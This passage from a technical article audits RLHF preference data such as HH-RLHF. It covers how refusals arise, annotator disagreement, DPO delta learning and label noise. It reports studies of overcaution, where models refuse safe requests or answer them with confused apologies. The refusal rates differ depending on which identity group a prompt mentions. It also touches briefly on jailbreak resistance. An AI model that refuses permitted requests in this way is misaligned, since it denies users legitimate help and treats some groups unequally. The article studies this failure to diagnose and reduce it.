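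The split into two tasks also left a gap in coverage. The helpful part mostly covers subjects like cooking, history and holidays, while the harmless part covers digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. Chehbouni and colleagues modelled the topics of each part and found only one in common, general conversation between a person and an assistant. To learn to tell dangerous requests from innocent ones that sound dangerous, a model needs pairs in which a proper answer to such an innocent request is chosen over a refusal. The audit did not count these pairs, but the split in topics suggests that they are rare.

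The researchers also searched the prompts for 50 identity terms. "Old", "young" and "American" were relatively more common in the helpful part, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" in the harmless part. The useful number for an auditor is the share of a term's prompts that come from red-teaming. If a term appeared in 2% of harmless prompts and 0.1% of helpful ones, that would be about 850 harmless prompts and 118 helpful ones in this dataset. Attempts to provoke the model would then make up 88% of the prompts with that term, compared with 26% of all prompts. A model could lower its loss by treating the word itself as a sign of red-teaming.

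### What models learned from the HH pairs

Other researchers have used the same dataset to study how RLHF affects trustworthiness more broadly. Chehbouni and colleagues ran a narrower test of what the harmlessness pairs add. They trained each of three base models without safety training (GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B) on three versions of the data: the helpful part alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version that excluded prompts containing any of the 50 identity terms. In each run, they fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers for one epoch (one pass through the data), then applied DPO for two.

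They tested the results on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound risky and 200 unsafe ones, and sampled 25 answers to each. These are the percentages of answers that counted as refusals:

| Model | Prompts | Helpful part only | Full HH | Identity terms filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Safe | 0.1 | 33.7 | 23.2 |
| GPT-2 Large | Unsafe | 0.1 | 61.2 | 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Safe | 0.1 | 16.0 | 17.2 |
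| Pythia 2.8B | Unsafe | 1.4 | 44.2 | 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | Safe | 0.1 | 26.0 | 21.4 |
| OPT 2.7B | Unsafe | 1.0 | 62.5 | 59.3 |

Refusals hid the models' readiness to go along with harmful requests. Abusive text also became much rarer, but did not disappear. When GPT-2 Large continued toxic passages from the web, the helpful-only version produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 54% of the passages, and the full-data version did so for 16%.

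The new failure was refusing safe requests or replying as if they were unclear. The full-data Pythia model answered a question about how to terminate a contract with an apology and a statement that it did not understand. GPT-2 Large gave a similar reply to a question about the plot of the *Terminator* films. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the full-data GPT-2 model's outputs and 0.1% of the helpful-only model's. The published comparison starts from helpful-only models, so it can't establish whether the base models ever did this, and therefore whether the full data introduced the failure or revealed it.

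Refusals of safe prompts also depended heavily on which group the prompt mentioned. The researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into each of 25 safe XSTest prompts about discrimination. The full-data GPT-2 model refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% for "older" and 30% for "young". The prompts were otherwise identical, so the term itself must have caused the difference. The ranking of refusal rates roughly follows the distribution of terms in the dataset, which fits the idea that the model had learned to associate some groups with harm.

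Filtering the data tests that idea more directly. It reduced refusals of safe prompts for almost every identity term, and across all of XSTest by 10.6 points in GPT-2 Large and 4.5 in OPT. But GPT-2 Large's refusals of unsafe prompts also fell by 12.1 points, so part of the effect may be a general drop in refusals. The filter removed about 6,700 pairs, including much of the training on racist abuse. Removing the same number of red-teaming pairs at random would have shown how much of the change came from the identity terms.

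Pythia is the exception, as its refusals of safe prompts rose slightly after filtering, from 16.0% to 17.2%, while its refusals of unsafe prompts fell by 4.9 points. The 1.2-point rise could easily be chance variation between training runs, and the researchers had tuned the training settings only on GPT-2 Large. Still, the result means the identity terms don't explain Pythia's refusals of safe prompts in general. The overlap between confused answers in the data and confused answers from the model is a better candidate.

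### How far the training test can be trusted

The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". This method counts an apology for not understanding as a refusal and misses refusals worded in unusual ways, so the 61.2% figure for GPT-2 Large includes both principled refusals and expressions of confusion. An auditor who wants to know what replaced a harmful answer should grade the replacements using the same categories used for the training data.

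The audit's models were also old and small, which matters more than usual here. Bai and colleagues found that preference training harmed the general abilities of their small models but not their large ones, and warned against extrapolating from small models alone. Their reward models did much worse than chance on one part of the data when trained only on the other, but large reward models trained on both could favour helpful answers and polite refusals as appropriate. Their largest assistants, with 52 billion parameters, were helpful and much less harmful. Bai and colleagues also skipped supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, which all the audit's models went through.

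Newer models show similar patterns at lower rates. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and used two of them to judge the answers, because keyword searches miss partial refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. Frequent refusals didn't guarantee safety. On one benchmark, Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model, refused 40.7% of benign prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of toxic ones, while both rates were below 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

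The two rates had a correlation of −0.03 across the 21 models, although a moderate relationship in either direction could go undetected in so small a sample. These results support the audit's description of the failure, but they don't show that HH caused it, because the models were trained in many different ways.

### Why weak answers can still improve a model

A dataset with as few acceptable answers as the audit found may still be useful for training. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the "delta", even when neither is better than what the model already writes.

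The reason lies in how the two training stages use an answer. Supervised fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely:

∇ log π(y⁺ | x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change. Apart from a constant factor, DPO moves the weights in this direction:

σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ]

Here m is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, so σ(−m) shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. Features that both answers share push the weights in opposite directions and largely cancel, so the model learns mostly from the features that differ. A chosen answer with three arithmetic mistakes can therefore be useful in a DPO pair if the rejected answer has six, even though it is bad for supervised fine-tuning, where the model copies the mistakes.

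A simple experiment with headings shows the contrast. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer before training. Geng and colleagues trained it on answers with fewer headings than that:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings chosen over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings chosen over three | 1.1 |
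| DPO, three headings chosen over three | 6.1 |

No answer in the DPO data had more than three headings, but the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. A small difference between the chosen and rejected answers can take the model far outside the range of its data if it points the same way in every pair. An auditor who looks only for extreme examples in the chosen answers would miss this cause.

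The idea also worked in full-scale post-training. The starting point was the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. The chosen answers came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that averaged 57.5, and the rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family that averaged 45.8. The larger model's answer always counted as better, without anyone judging individual answers. DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu model's average to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used answers from much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0.

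*Research in the Wild*, a set of slides about this work (Geng and Lambert, 2026), includes an example that clearly separates the effects of fine-tuning and DPO. The SFT model solved 76.0% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Fine-tuning it on answers from a Llama model of about the same ability lowered its score to 70.3%, and fine-tuning it on answers from a much weaker Llama lowered its score to 46.4%. DPO with the stronger Llama's answers chosen over the weaker one's raised the SFT model's score to 81.5%.

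Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, where a model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct direction. Training a student to prefer one teacher's labels over another's moves it along the difference between the two teachers' directions. If the preferred teacher is more accurate, this difference points partly in the correct direction, however poor both teachers are. The rest of the difference is error, which does little damage unless it lines up with the student's errors, and in a space with many dimensions it rarely does. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student when the space has more than 2,000 dimensions. In the proof, however, the teachers' errors are random, while real language models trained on the same web text may well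 share mistakes.

### When the difference points the wrong way

A larger difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers helped only up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from the answers of Qwen models of different sizes and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5. Benchmark results improved until the average difference reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training on pairs in which a 72-billion-parameter model's answer was chosen over that of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the trained model worse and lowered the probabilities it assigned to both answers. The researchers suspect the model was learning to avoid rejected answers that were better than its own.

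The paper's safety tests are more relevant to an audit. The best Qwen pairs raised the benchmark average by 6.2 points, but the model's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The paper suggests this happened because the chosen model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, was easier to jailbreak than the smaller, rejected one. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the Llama pairs the chosen model resisted jailbreaks better than the rejected one, and the trained model's score still fell, to 82.0. With the original Tülu 3 data, it fell to 79.1. The paper also suggests that the shared Tülu 3 prompts don't bring out useful differences in safety, which fits all three results better. That would be the kind of coverage gap the fourth step of the procedure is meant to find.

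This helps explain the HH results. In the detective pair, the difference between the answers points towards less harm, and enough pairs like it could make a model less harmful than any answer in them. When a confused reply is preferred to a harmful one, the difference points towards both less harm and more confusion. The trained models changed in both ways. DPO may not be the only cause, because these models first learned to imitate the chosen answers, and the harmless part had nearly four unhelpful answers for every acceptable one. Testing the checkpoint between the two stages would have helped separate their effects, but the published results cover only the finished models.

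An auditor should therefore grade the same data differently for each stage. For supervised fine-tuning, the relevant number is the 11.8%, since the model learns to imitate its training text. For DPO, the auditor needs to know what differs between the two answers, and whether any undesirable trait differs along with quality.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how easily the second problem arises when all chosen answers come from one model and all rejected answers from another. Suppose a style feature, such as bullet points, appears in a share p₊ of the chosen answers and p₋ of the rejected ones. Someone who sees only this feature, and tosses a coin when the two answers match, will identify the chosen answer with probability

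1/2 + |p₊ − p₋| / 2

If bullet points appear in 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones, a rule that picks the answer with bullet points, and guesses at random when both or neither have them, will identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models won't lower that figure. The check has to cover each topic separately, because if bullet points are more common in chosen answers in mathematics but in rejected answers in coding, the two effects can cancel in the total while the model learns both. A hand-made list covers only the features that someone thought of, so researchers have developed automated ways to discover others.

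In their experiments, such pairs, drawn from two fixed models, lowered a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 0.14 points. The original OLMo 2 preference data, which used answers from many models and a language model as judge, raised it by 4.8 points. Drawing answers from more models recovered part of this difference for most of the models they trained, even without a judge. The poor result for pairs from two models is hard to reconcile with that of Geng and colleagues, who had used a single pair of Qwen models to match the performance of the same kind of data on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The two teams trained models of different sizes and mostly used different source models, and no one has yet shown which of these differences matters.

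The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an attempt to improve the preference data by using stronger source models. This brought no gain, probably because the chosen and rejected answers had become equally good. The team then made sure that the pairs contained weak answers, and combined judged pairs with pairs based on model size. The two kinds of pairs improved different skills. Geng and Lambert list some problems that came up along the way, including models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Comparing two answers can't correct this error if both give a wrong name.

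Poor results after DPO don't always come from the pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on pairs with a large Qwen model's answers chosen over a very small one's, after which accuracy fell below that of the SFT model. The same recipe had caused no such drop in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and the suspected cause was the mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among those parts. With that mechanism switched off during DPO, training on the same dataset improved the answers and preserved the model's reasoning.

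## Measuring disagreement between annotators

An auditor can see what a model could learn from a pair by reading its two answers, but can't tell whether a second annotator would have made the same choice. HH-RLHF records only one crowdworker's choice for each pair, so it doesn't show which choices most people would share. To find out, an auditor has to collect more labels or use a dataset that includes each annotator's vote.

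### Agreement with others and with oneself

Raw agreement is the share of answer pairs on which two annotators choose the same answer, averaged over everyone who labelled the same pairs. It is a better measure than the share of pairs on which anyone dissents, which grows with the number of annotators. If each annotator independently picks the more popular answer 85% of the time, any two agree on 74.5% of pairs regardless of panel size, but at least one dissents on 38% of pairs in a panel of three and 56% in a panel of five.

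Two people who toss coins will agree half the time, so researchers usually report a chance-corrected coefficient as well. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement two people would reach by choosing at random in their usual proportions. Suppose 100 pairs each contain a refusal and an answer. Anna prefers the refusal on 60 of them, Ben prefers it on 50, and they agree on 70. By chance, both would pick the refusal in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs and both would pick the answer in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. So pₑ is 0.5, and κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

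Kappa depends on how the auditor codes the choices. Suppose Anna and Ben label another 200 pairs, each prefer the answer to the refusal in 180 of them, and make the same choice in 170. Chance agreement is then 82%, and kappa is only 0.17. If the auditor had recorded the same choices as "left" and "right", on a screen that shuffles the two sides, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. Both figures are correct, and the higher one shows that Anna and Ben agree far more often than they would by choosing at random. But 0.17 is the relevant figure for an audit of refusals, because it shows that, apart from a shared habit of preferring answers, they barely agree on which requests deserve a refusal.

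Neither measure can separate people with firm, opposite views from people who would choose differently tomorrow. For that, the auditor needs repeat labels, where the same person judges the same pair twice. Let qᵢ be the probability that annotator i picks the refusal in a given pair. If people don't remember their earlier choices, then

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 · Var(qᵢ)

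If every annotator picks the refusal 60% of the time, they agree with each other and with their own repeated labels 52% of the time. If instead 60% of annotators always pick the refusal and 40% never do, they still agree with each other 52% of the time, but they always agree with themselves. With only one label per annotator, the two cases would look the same.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest showing each annotator 5 to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between and 15 to 20 repeats per person. Repeating 5% of items adds about 5% to the cost. This check will catch most people who click at random, but it can't rank the others, because with only 20 repeats, someone who would make the same choice 80% of the time in the long run may score anywhere from 60% to 95%.

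### Why annotators disagree

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets whose public releases contained only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers called a pair contested if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this standard, 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 were contested. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the samples with high disagreement, so an audit of that release would have overstated how much the annotators agreed.

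The researchers then read samples of contested pairs and assigned causes to each, often more than one:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
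| An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Errors were a factor in at most a quarter of these pairs, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not mistakes. That seems right for length and format. But they inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, and their classifications matched only moderately well (kappa just under 0.6). They also had no repeat labels, so they could easily have mistaken a choice made without any settled view for a matter of taste.

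Annotators disagree for several reasons, and each needs its own check. Some prompts are unclear. Given "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one reply introduced itself as a database and the other displayed a command line. Adding the missing detail and collecting new labels should reduce that disagreement. Differences in taste persist when people label the same pair again, and they show up across subjects, as when someone picks the shorter answer about both cooking and physics. Differences in values also persist, but they cluster on questions such as whether a model should discuss physical punishment of pets. People may also read the instructions differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Because both will label consistently, only an interview is likely to reveal this.

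When specialists agree with each other on pairs that divide other annotators, the disagreement reflects a lack of expertise. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time, and a group of AI annotators about 64%. Laypeople can also agree on the wrong answer, so a high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are correct.

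### Filtering inconsistent annotators

Some people answer without a settled view, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should test for this before deciding how to combine votes. They studied PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful a prompt was. In PRISM they found 44 cases where one person had scored an identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved content nobody could plausibly have a preference about. Because they selected the cases for inconsistency, the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how common it is.

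Wording also mattered. On three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that one researcher judged equivalent, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the same request. These are ratings of single items, though, and a person's use of a scale can drift while their preference between two answers stays the same.

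The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. The test behind these figures doesn't use repeat labels. Language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers calculated for each person and theme:

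inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings of privacy prompts vary as much as their ratings of unrelated prompts. The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio, and the more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that difference.

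To count flips, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took the majority view on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the consistent half voted and on 11 when only the inconsistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be 11% and the total of 28 would be almost 19%, which means the published 18.6% probably includes both comparisons. Drawing panels from randomly chosen halves would have shown how many close verdicts flip by chance.

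This filter probably removes more than noise. Suppose one person gives a harm rating of 10 to a question about how a school records grades and 70 to a request for pupils' personal details, while another rates both at 90. The first person's ratings vary more within the privacy theme, but that person may have read more carefully. Inconsistency also correlated at −0.65 with the average harm rating, so the filter would mostly remove people who see less harm. Age, politics, education and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which suggests that the filter wouldn't single out one demographic group, but it would still leave one point of view underrepresented. Repeat labels are a much safer basis for excluding someone. Even then, the auditor should check whether the excluded people lean one way on the failure under study. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet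 shown whether such filtering improves reward models.

### How a split becomes a habit

Suppose that 60% of annotators want a model to refuse a certain kind of request, 40% want an answer, and the starting model refuses half the time. A reward model that fits every label scores refusals ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 higher than answers. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of refusal by 1.5, and the model refuses 60% of the time. At β = 5, where the KL penalty has a fifth of its weight at β = 1, training multiplies the odds by 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and the model refuses about 88% of the time.

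Keeping only the majority label makes this worse. If five random annotators vote on each pair, the refusal wins the vote on 68% of pairs, and the reward model treats those verdicts as if they were individual opinions:

| Labels used for training | Reward gap | Refusals at β = 1 (KL weight 1) | Refusals at β = 5 (KL weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every individual label | 0.41 | 60% | 88% |
| Majority of five | 0.77 | 68% | 98% |

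A larger panel would raise these rates further, because the 60% side would win the majority vote more often. A developer who pays for more annotators but keeps only the majority label therefore gets a less accurate picture of what people want.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that RLHF reproduces the reward model's preference split only if β is 1 and the starting model favours neither response. Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, the inverse of the optimisation strength. With no KL penalty, the trained model always gives the response preferred by a 51% majority. This is one reason why preference training can reduce the variety of a model's outputs. The paper proposes replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the optimal model matches the split exactly. In experiments, a practical version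 of this reduced the mismatch by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

If 60% of users want a refusal and 40% want an answer, a model that matches this split by refusing 60% of the time at random satisfies fewer people than one that always refuses. It disappoints 40% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 48% of users overall, while always refusing disappoints 40%. Doing better than that requires information about the user or a reply that both groups accept.

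The uniform habit can also hide a failure. Suppose the requests are about children's doses of a common painkiller, and the 40% who want an answer include most of the nurses. The starting model gives a wrong dose in 30% of its answers, which is 15% of all replies. If the labels don't distinguish right doses from wrong ones, training at β = 5, where the KL penalty is weak, cuts wrong doses to 3.5% of replies only because the model answers less often. Of the doses it does give, 30% are still wrong. The nurses, who could have spotted the mistake, now rarely see an answer. To find the failure, the auditor has to calculate the error rate among answers as well as among all replies.

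In practice, reward models score two answers almost as far apart when annotators disagree as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 points when they strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every individual label should have narrowed the gap for contested pairs. It made the predictions less extreme, but the models still couldn't distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. A language model used as a judge didn't distinguish them either, picking a winner for 74% of contested pairs and 73% of agreed ones on MultiPref.

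### What a single reward averages over

The annotator's identity affects the label, but an ordinary reward model doesn't receive it as input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call any such information hidden context. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant has a utility of −1 for 80% of users and +10 for the other 20%. The average utility is +1.2, but responses that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

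The paper proves that a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other candidates. The fit brings each answer's predicted wins as close as it can to its actual wins, and a higher score always means more predicted wins. (The proof assumes unlimited labels, evenly sampled pairs and a small penalty on large scores.)

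This rule can overrule a majority. Suppose the contested request now has three possible replies. The 60% group ranks a refusal first, a careful answer second and a blunt answer last. The 40% group ranks the careful answer first, the blunt answer second and the refusal last.

| Reply | Wins against refusal | Wins against careful answer | Wins against blunt answer | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
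| Refusal | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Careful answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Blunt answer | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The careful answer earns the highest reward, even though 60% of people prefer the refusal to it. If the dataset didn't include the blunt answer, the refusal would win. So the choice of candidate answers can decide which group prevails, even if no annotator's preferences change. Annotators can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% group falsely claimed to prefer the blunt answer to the careful one, the careful answer's count would fall to 40% and the refusal would win.

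Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the averaging is harmless if hidden context disturbs every answer in the same way, as random flips roughly do. The reward model then still ranks answers by their average value to people. In general, though, no method can recover that average from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't show how much each person cares.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In the simplest version, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a spread s for each answer, and the probability that answer a beats answer b is

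P(a beats b) = Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread suggests that people judge the answer by different standards. For a whole dataset, the researchers calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers themselves. The remainder is their estimate of the effect of hidden context.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, without marking which pairs came from the helpful part and which from the harmless part. The r² was 0.89 for the helpful part and 0.77 for the harmless part, but fell to 0.53 when they were combined, so the method detected the mixture. The researchers then tested how often reward models preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on jailbreak prompts. An ordinary model trained on both parts did so 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that scored each answer near the bottom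 of its range did so 13.4% of the time, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Without this cautious scoring, the distributional model's rate was 32.1%, so the improvement came from the scoring method. The researchers did not train a language model on these rewards, so the effect on actual replies is unknown.

The mixture in HH-RLHF was also an easy case because it combined two conflicting sets of instructions. Zhang and colleagues tried the same training loss on the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Given one pair that annotators disagreed on and one they agreed on, the model identified the contested pair only 55% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. It was also much worse than an ordinary reward model at predicting which answer people preferred. A revised version, which used ties and the strength of each preference, restored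 that accuracy and identified contested pairs 62% and 58% of the time. Those rates are still too low for the model to replace asking several people.

### Deciding whose judgement counts

Cautious scoring also favors some people over others, because it gives priority to whoever dislikes an answer most. In the Pell Grant example, the worst result of mentioning the grant is −1 and the worst result of leaving it out is 0, so a cautious reward model would also score the answer without the grant higher. This caution is sensible for weapons instructions, but it doesn't help the low-income students.

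Even a developer who knew exactly who wanted a refusal, and how strongly, would still have to choose a policy. Coyne argues that how a developer should treat disagreement depends on why they asked the annotators. The InstructGPT researchers wanted annotators who would apply the researchers' own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cutoff when selecting them. For that purpose, disagreement is mostly error, and a majority label is usually good enough. The same is true when annotators provide evidence about a fact, such as a correct dose.

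If the annotators' role is to show what the public thinks, a 60/40 split is useful information that a majority label discards. If they have the authority to decide on the public's behalf, a majority vote may be fair, but only if the panel represents the public, and few annotator pools do. "Jury Learning", which Coyne quotes, presents a method that lets a developer choose whose votes count and in what proportion. It concludes that no classifier of toxic comments can please every user and that "we have to make a choice".

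Coyne recommends splitting the annotation task into separate questions and handling each according to its purpose. For the painkiller requests, pharmacists could check the dose, users could set the length of the reply, and the developer could decide when to refuse and publish the reasons. An auditor should ask for the individual votes, the voting rule, any filters and the purpose of each question. Without this information, nobody outside the company can tell whether an 88% refusal rate reflects a deliberate policy or is an unintended result of a 60/40 split and a weak KL penalty.

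## Separating random label errors from systematic ones

Individual votes show how much annotators disagree, but not how often they are wrong or whether their mistakes consistently favor one kind of answer. An annotator who misclicks on a fifth of pairs makes random errors, unrelated to what the answers say. These mostly weaken the training signal. An annotator who picks the wrong answer on a fifth of pairs because it sounds more confident makes just as many errors, but they are systematic and can change which answers the model learns to prefer.

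If a share η of labels flips at random, an answer that should win a share q of comparisons wins this share of the recorded ones:

q′ = (1 − η) · q + η · (1 − q)

Flipping 20% of labels at random turns a 73% preference into about 64%, and the reward gap falls from 1 to 0.57. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. If the labels favour agreement, training at β = 1 raises that rate to 31%, compared with 40% without the flips. If the labels oppose agreement, the rate falls to 12% instead of 8%. Random errors therefore leave more of the starting model's behaviour in place, including any faults it kept from the base model.

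Random flips shrink the largest gaps the most. In the earlier example, the advice to stop taking a prescribed medicine lost 999 comparisons in 1,000, a gap of 6.9 points. With 20% of labels flipped at random, it loses about 80% of comparisons, and the gap falls to 1.4. If the starting model gives such advice in 2% of its answers, training at β = 1 cuts this to about one answer in 50,000 with clean labels, but only to one in 200 with the noisy ones. Real annotators probably make fewer mistakes on such clear cases than on close ones, so this example is pessimistic.

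A developer can offset the average shrinkage by optimising harder. With a gap of 0.57, raising β to 1.76 brings agreement back to 40%. No single β restores every gap, though, since the medical example would need a β of about 5. Stronger optimisation also can't remove sampling error, the chance variation from a limited number of labels. With 100 clean labels, the standard error of the fitted gap is about 0.23. With flipped labels it is 0.21, but the higher β scales it up to 0.37. The developer would need about 2.6 times as many labels to restore the original precision.

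Sampling error is most serious for rare failures. Suppose only 11 pairs in a dataset contrast a failure with a good answer, and the good answer should win 73% of the time. If the labels are clean, there is a 5% chance that most of them favour the failure. With 20% random flips, that chance rises to 17%. When most labels favour the failure, the reward gap has the wrong sign, and a larger β makes the failure more common.

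### Flipping labels on purpose

An error rate near 20% is plausible for human data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites a 73% agreement rate between annotators on general instructions. If each comparison had a single right answer and all disagreement came from random errors, that agreement rate would imply an error rate of about 16%.

Shen and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by flipping labels in four public datasets: HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each dataset. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of their best accuracy. They conclude that performance is unaffected until the flip rate reaches 30 to 40%.

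That conclusion is too favorable, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A reward model that falls from 70% to 63% accuracy keeps 90% of its accuracy but only 65% of its lead over guessing. The worst result, for Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, would lower a reward model's accuracy from 70% to 55%.

Confidence also fell as the flip rate rose, with the predicted probability that the chosen answer would win moving towards 50%. It moved fastest for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier to begin with. Accuracy holds up better than confidence because the better answer still wins most comparisons as long as fewer than half the labels flip, though by a smaller margin.

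A low calibration error doesn't show that the labels were clean. Expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.183 to 0.086 for UltraFeedback with 30% of labels flipped. A reward model that gives both answers a 50% chance on every pair has a calibration error of zero, even though it is useless.

Stable accuracy can also hide a complete reversal on a rare behaviour. If 50 of 10,000 test pairs involve the failure under audit, and the reward model goes from ranking all 50 correctly to ranking all 50 wrongly, its overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. An auditor should report both the accuracy and the average reward gap on those 50 pairs, because the gap can shrink even if the rankings stay correct.

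*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports how label noise affects the trained language model. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Models trained with 45% noise still won more than half of their comparisons, but completely random labels made models worse, because such labels contain no preference and training could only fit chance patterns.

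More recent experiments used DPO. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that plain DPO was highly sensitive to random flips of 10 to 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. As the rate rose, the trained models won fewer comparisons and resisted attacks less well. *PLC-DPO* (2026) flipped 5 to 30% of the training labels for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its method estimates whether each pair has a correct label, a flipped label or no clear winner, and it outperformed the other noise-resistant methods at every flip rate. The estimates depend on the score difference between the two answers, so the method could classify a correct label as flipped if it contradicts the model's existing tendencies.

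Repeated rounds of training can worsen the damage. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), with 70% of the HH labels flipped, the win rate fell from 49.2% after the first round to 42.8% after the third. With most labels wrong, further training mostly reinforces the mistakes.

Reward accuracy can improve while the trained model's behaviour gets worse. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tested a method that also uses labels marking which of two preferences is stronger. In one version, label noise slightly raised accuracy on test pairs while the trained model's win rate fell.

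### Errors that lean one way

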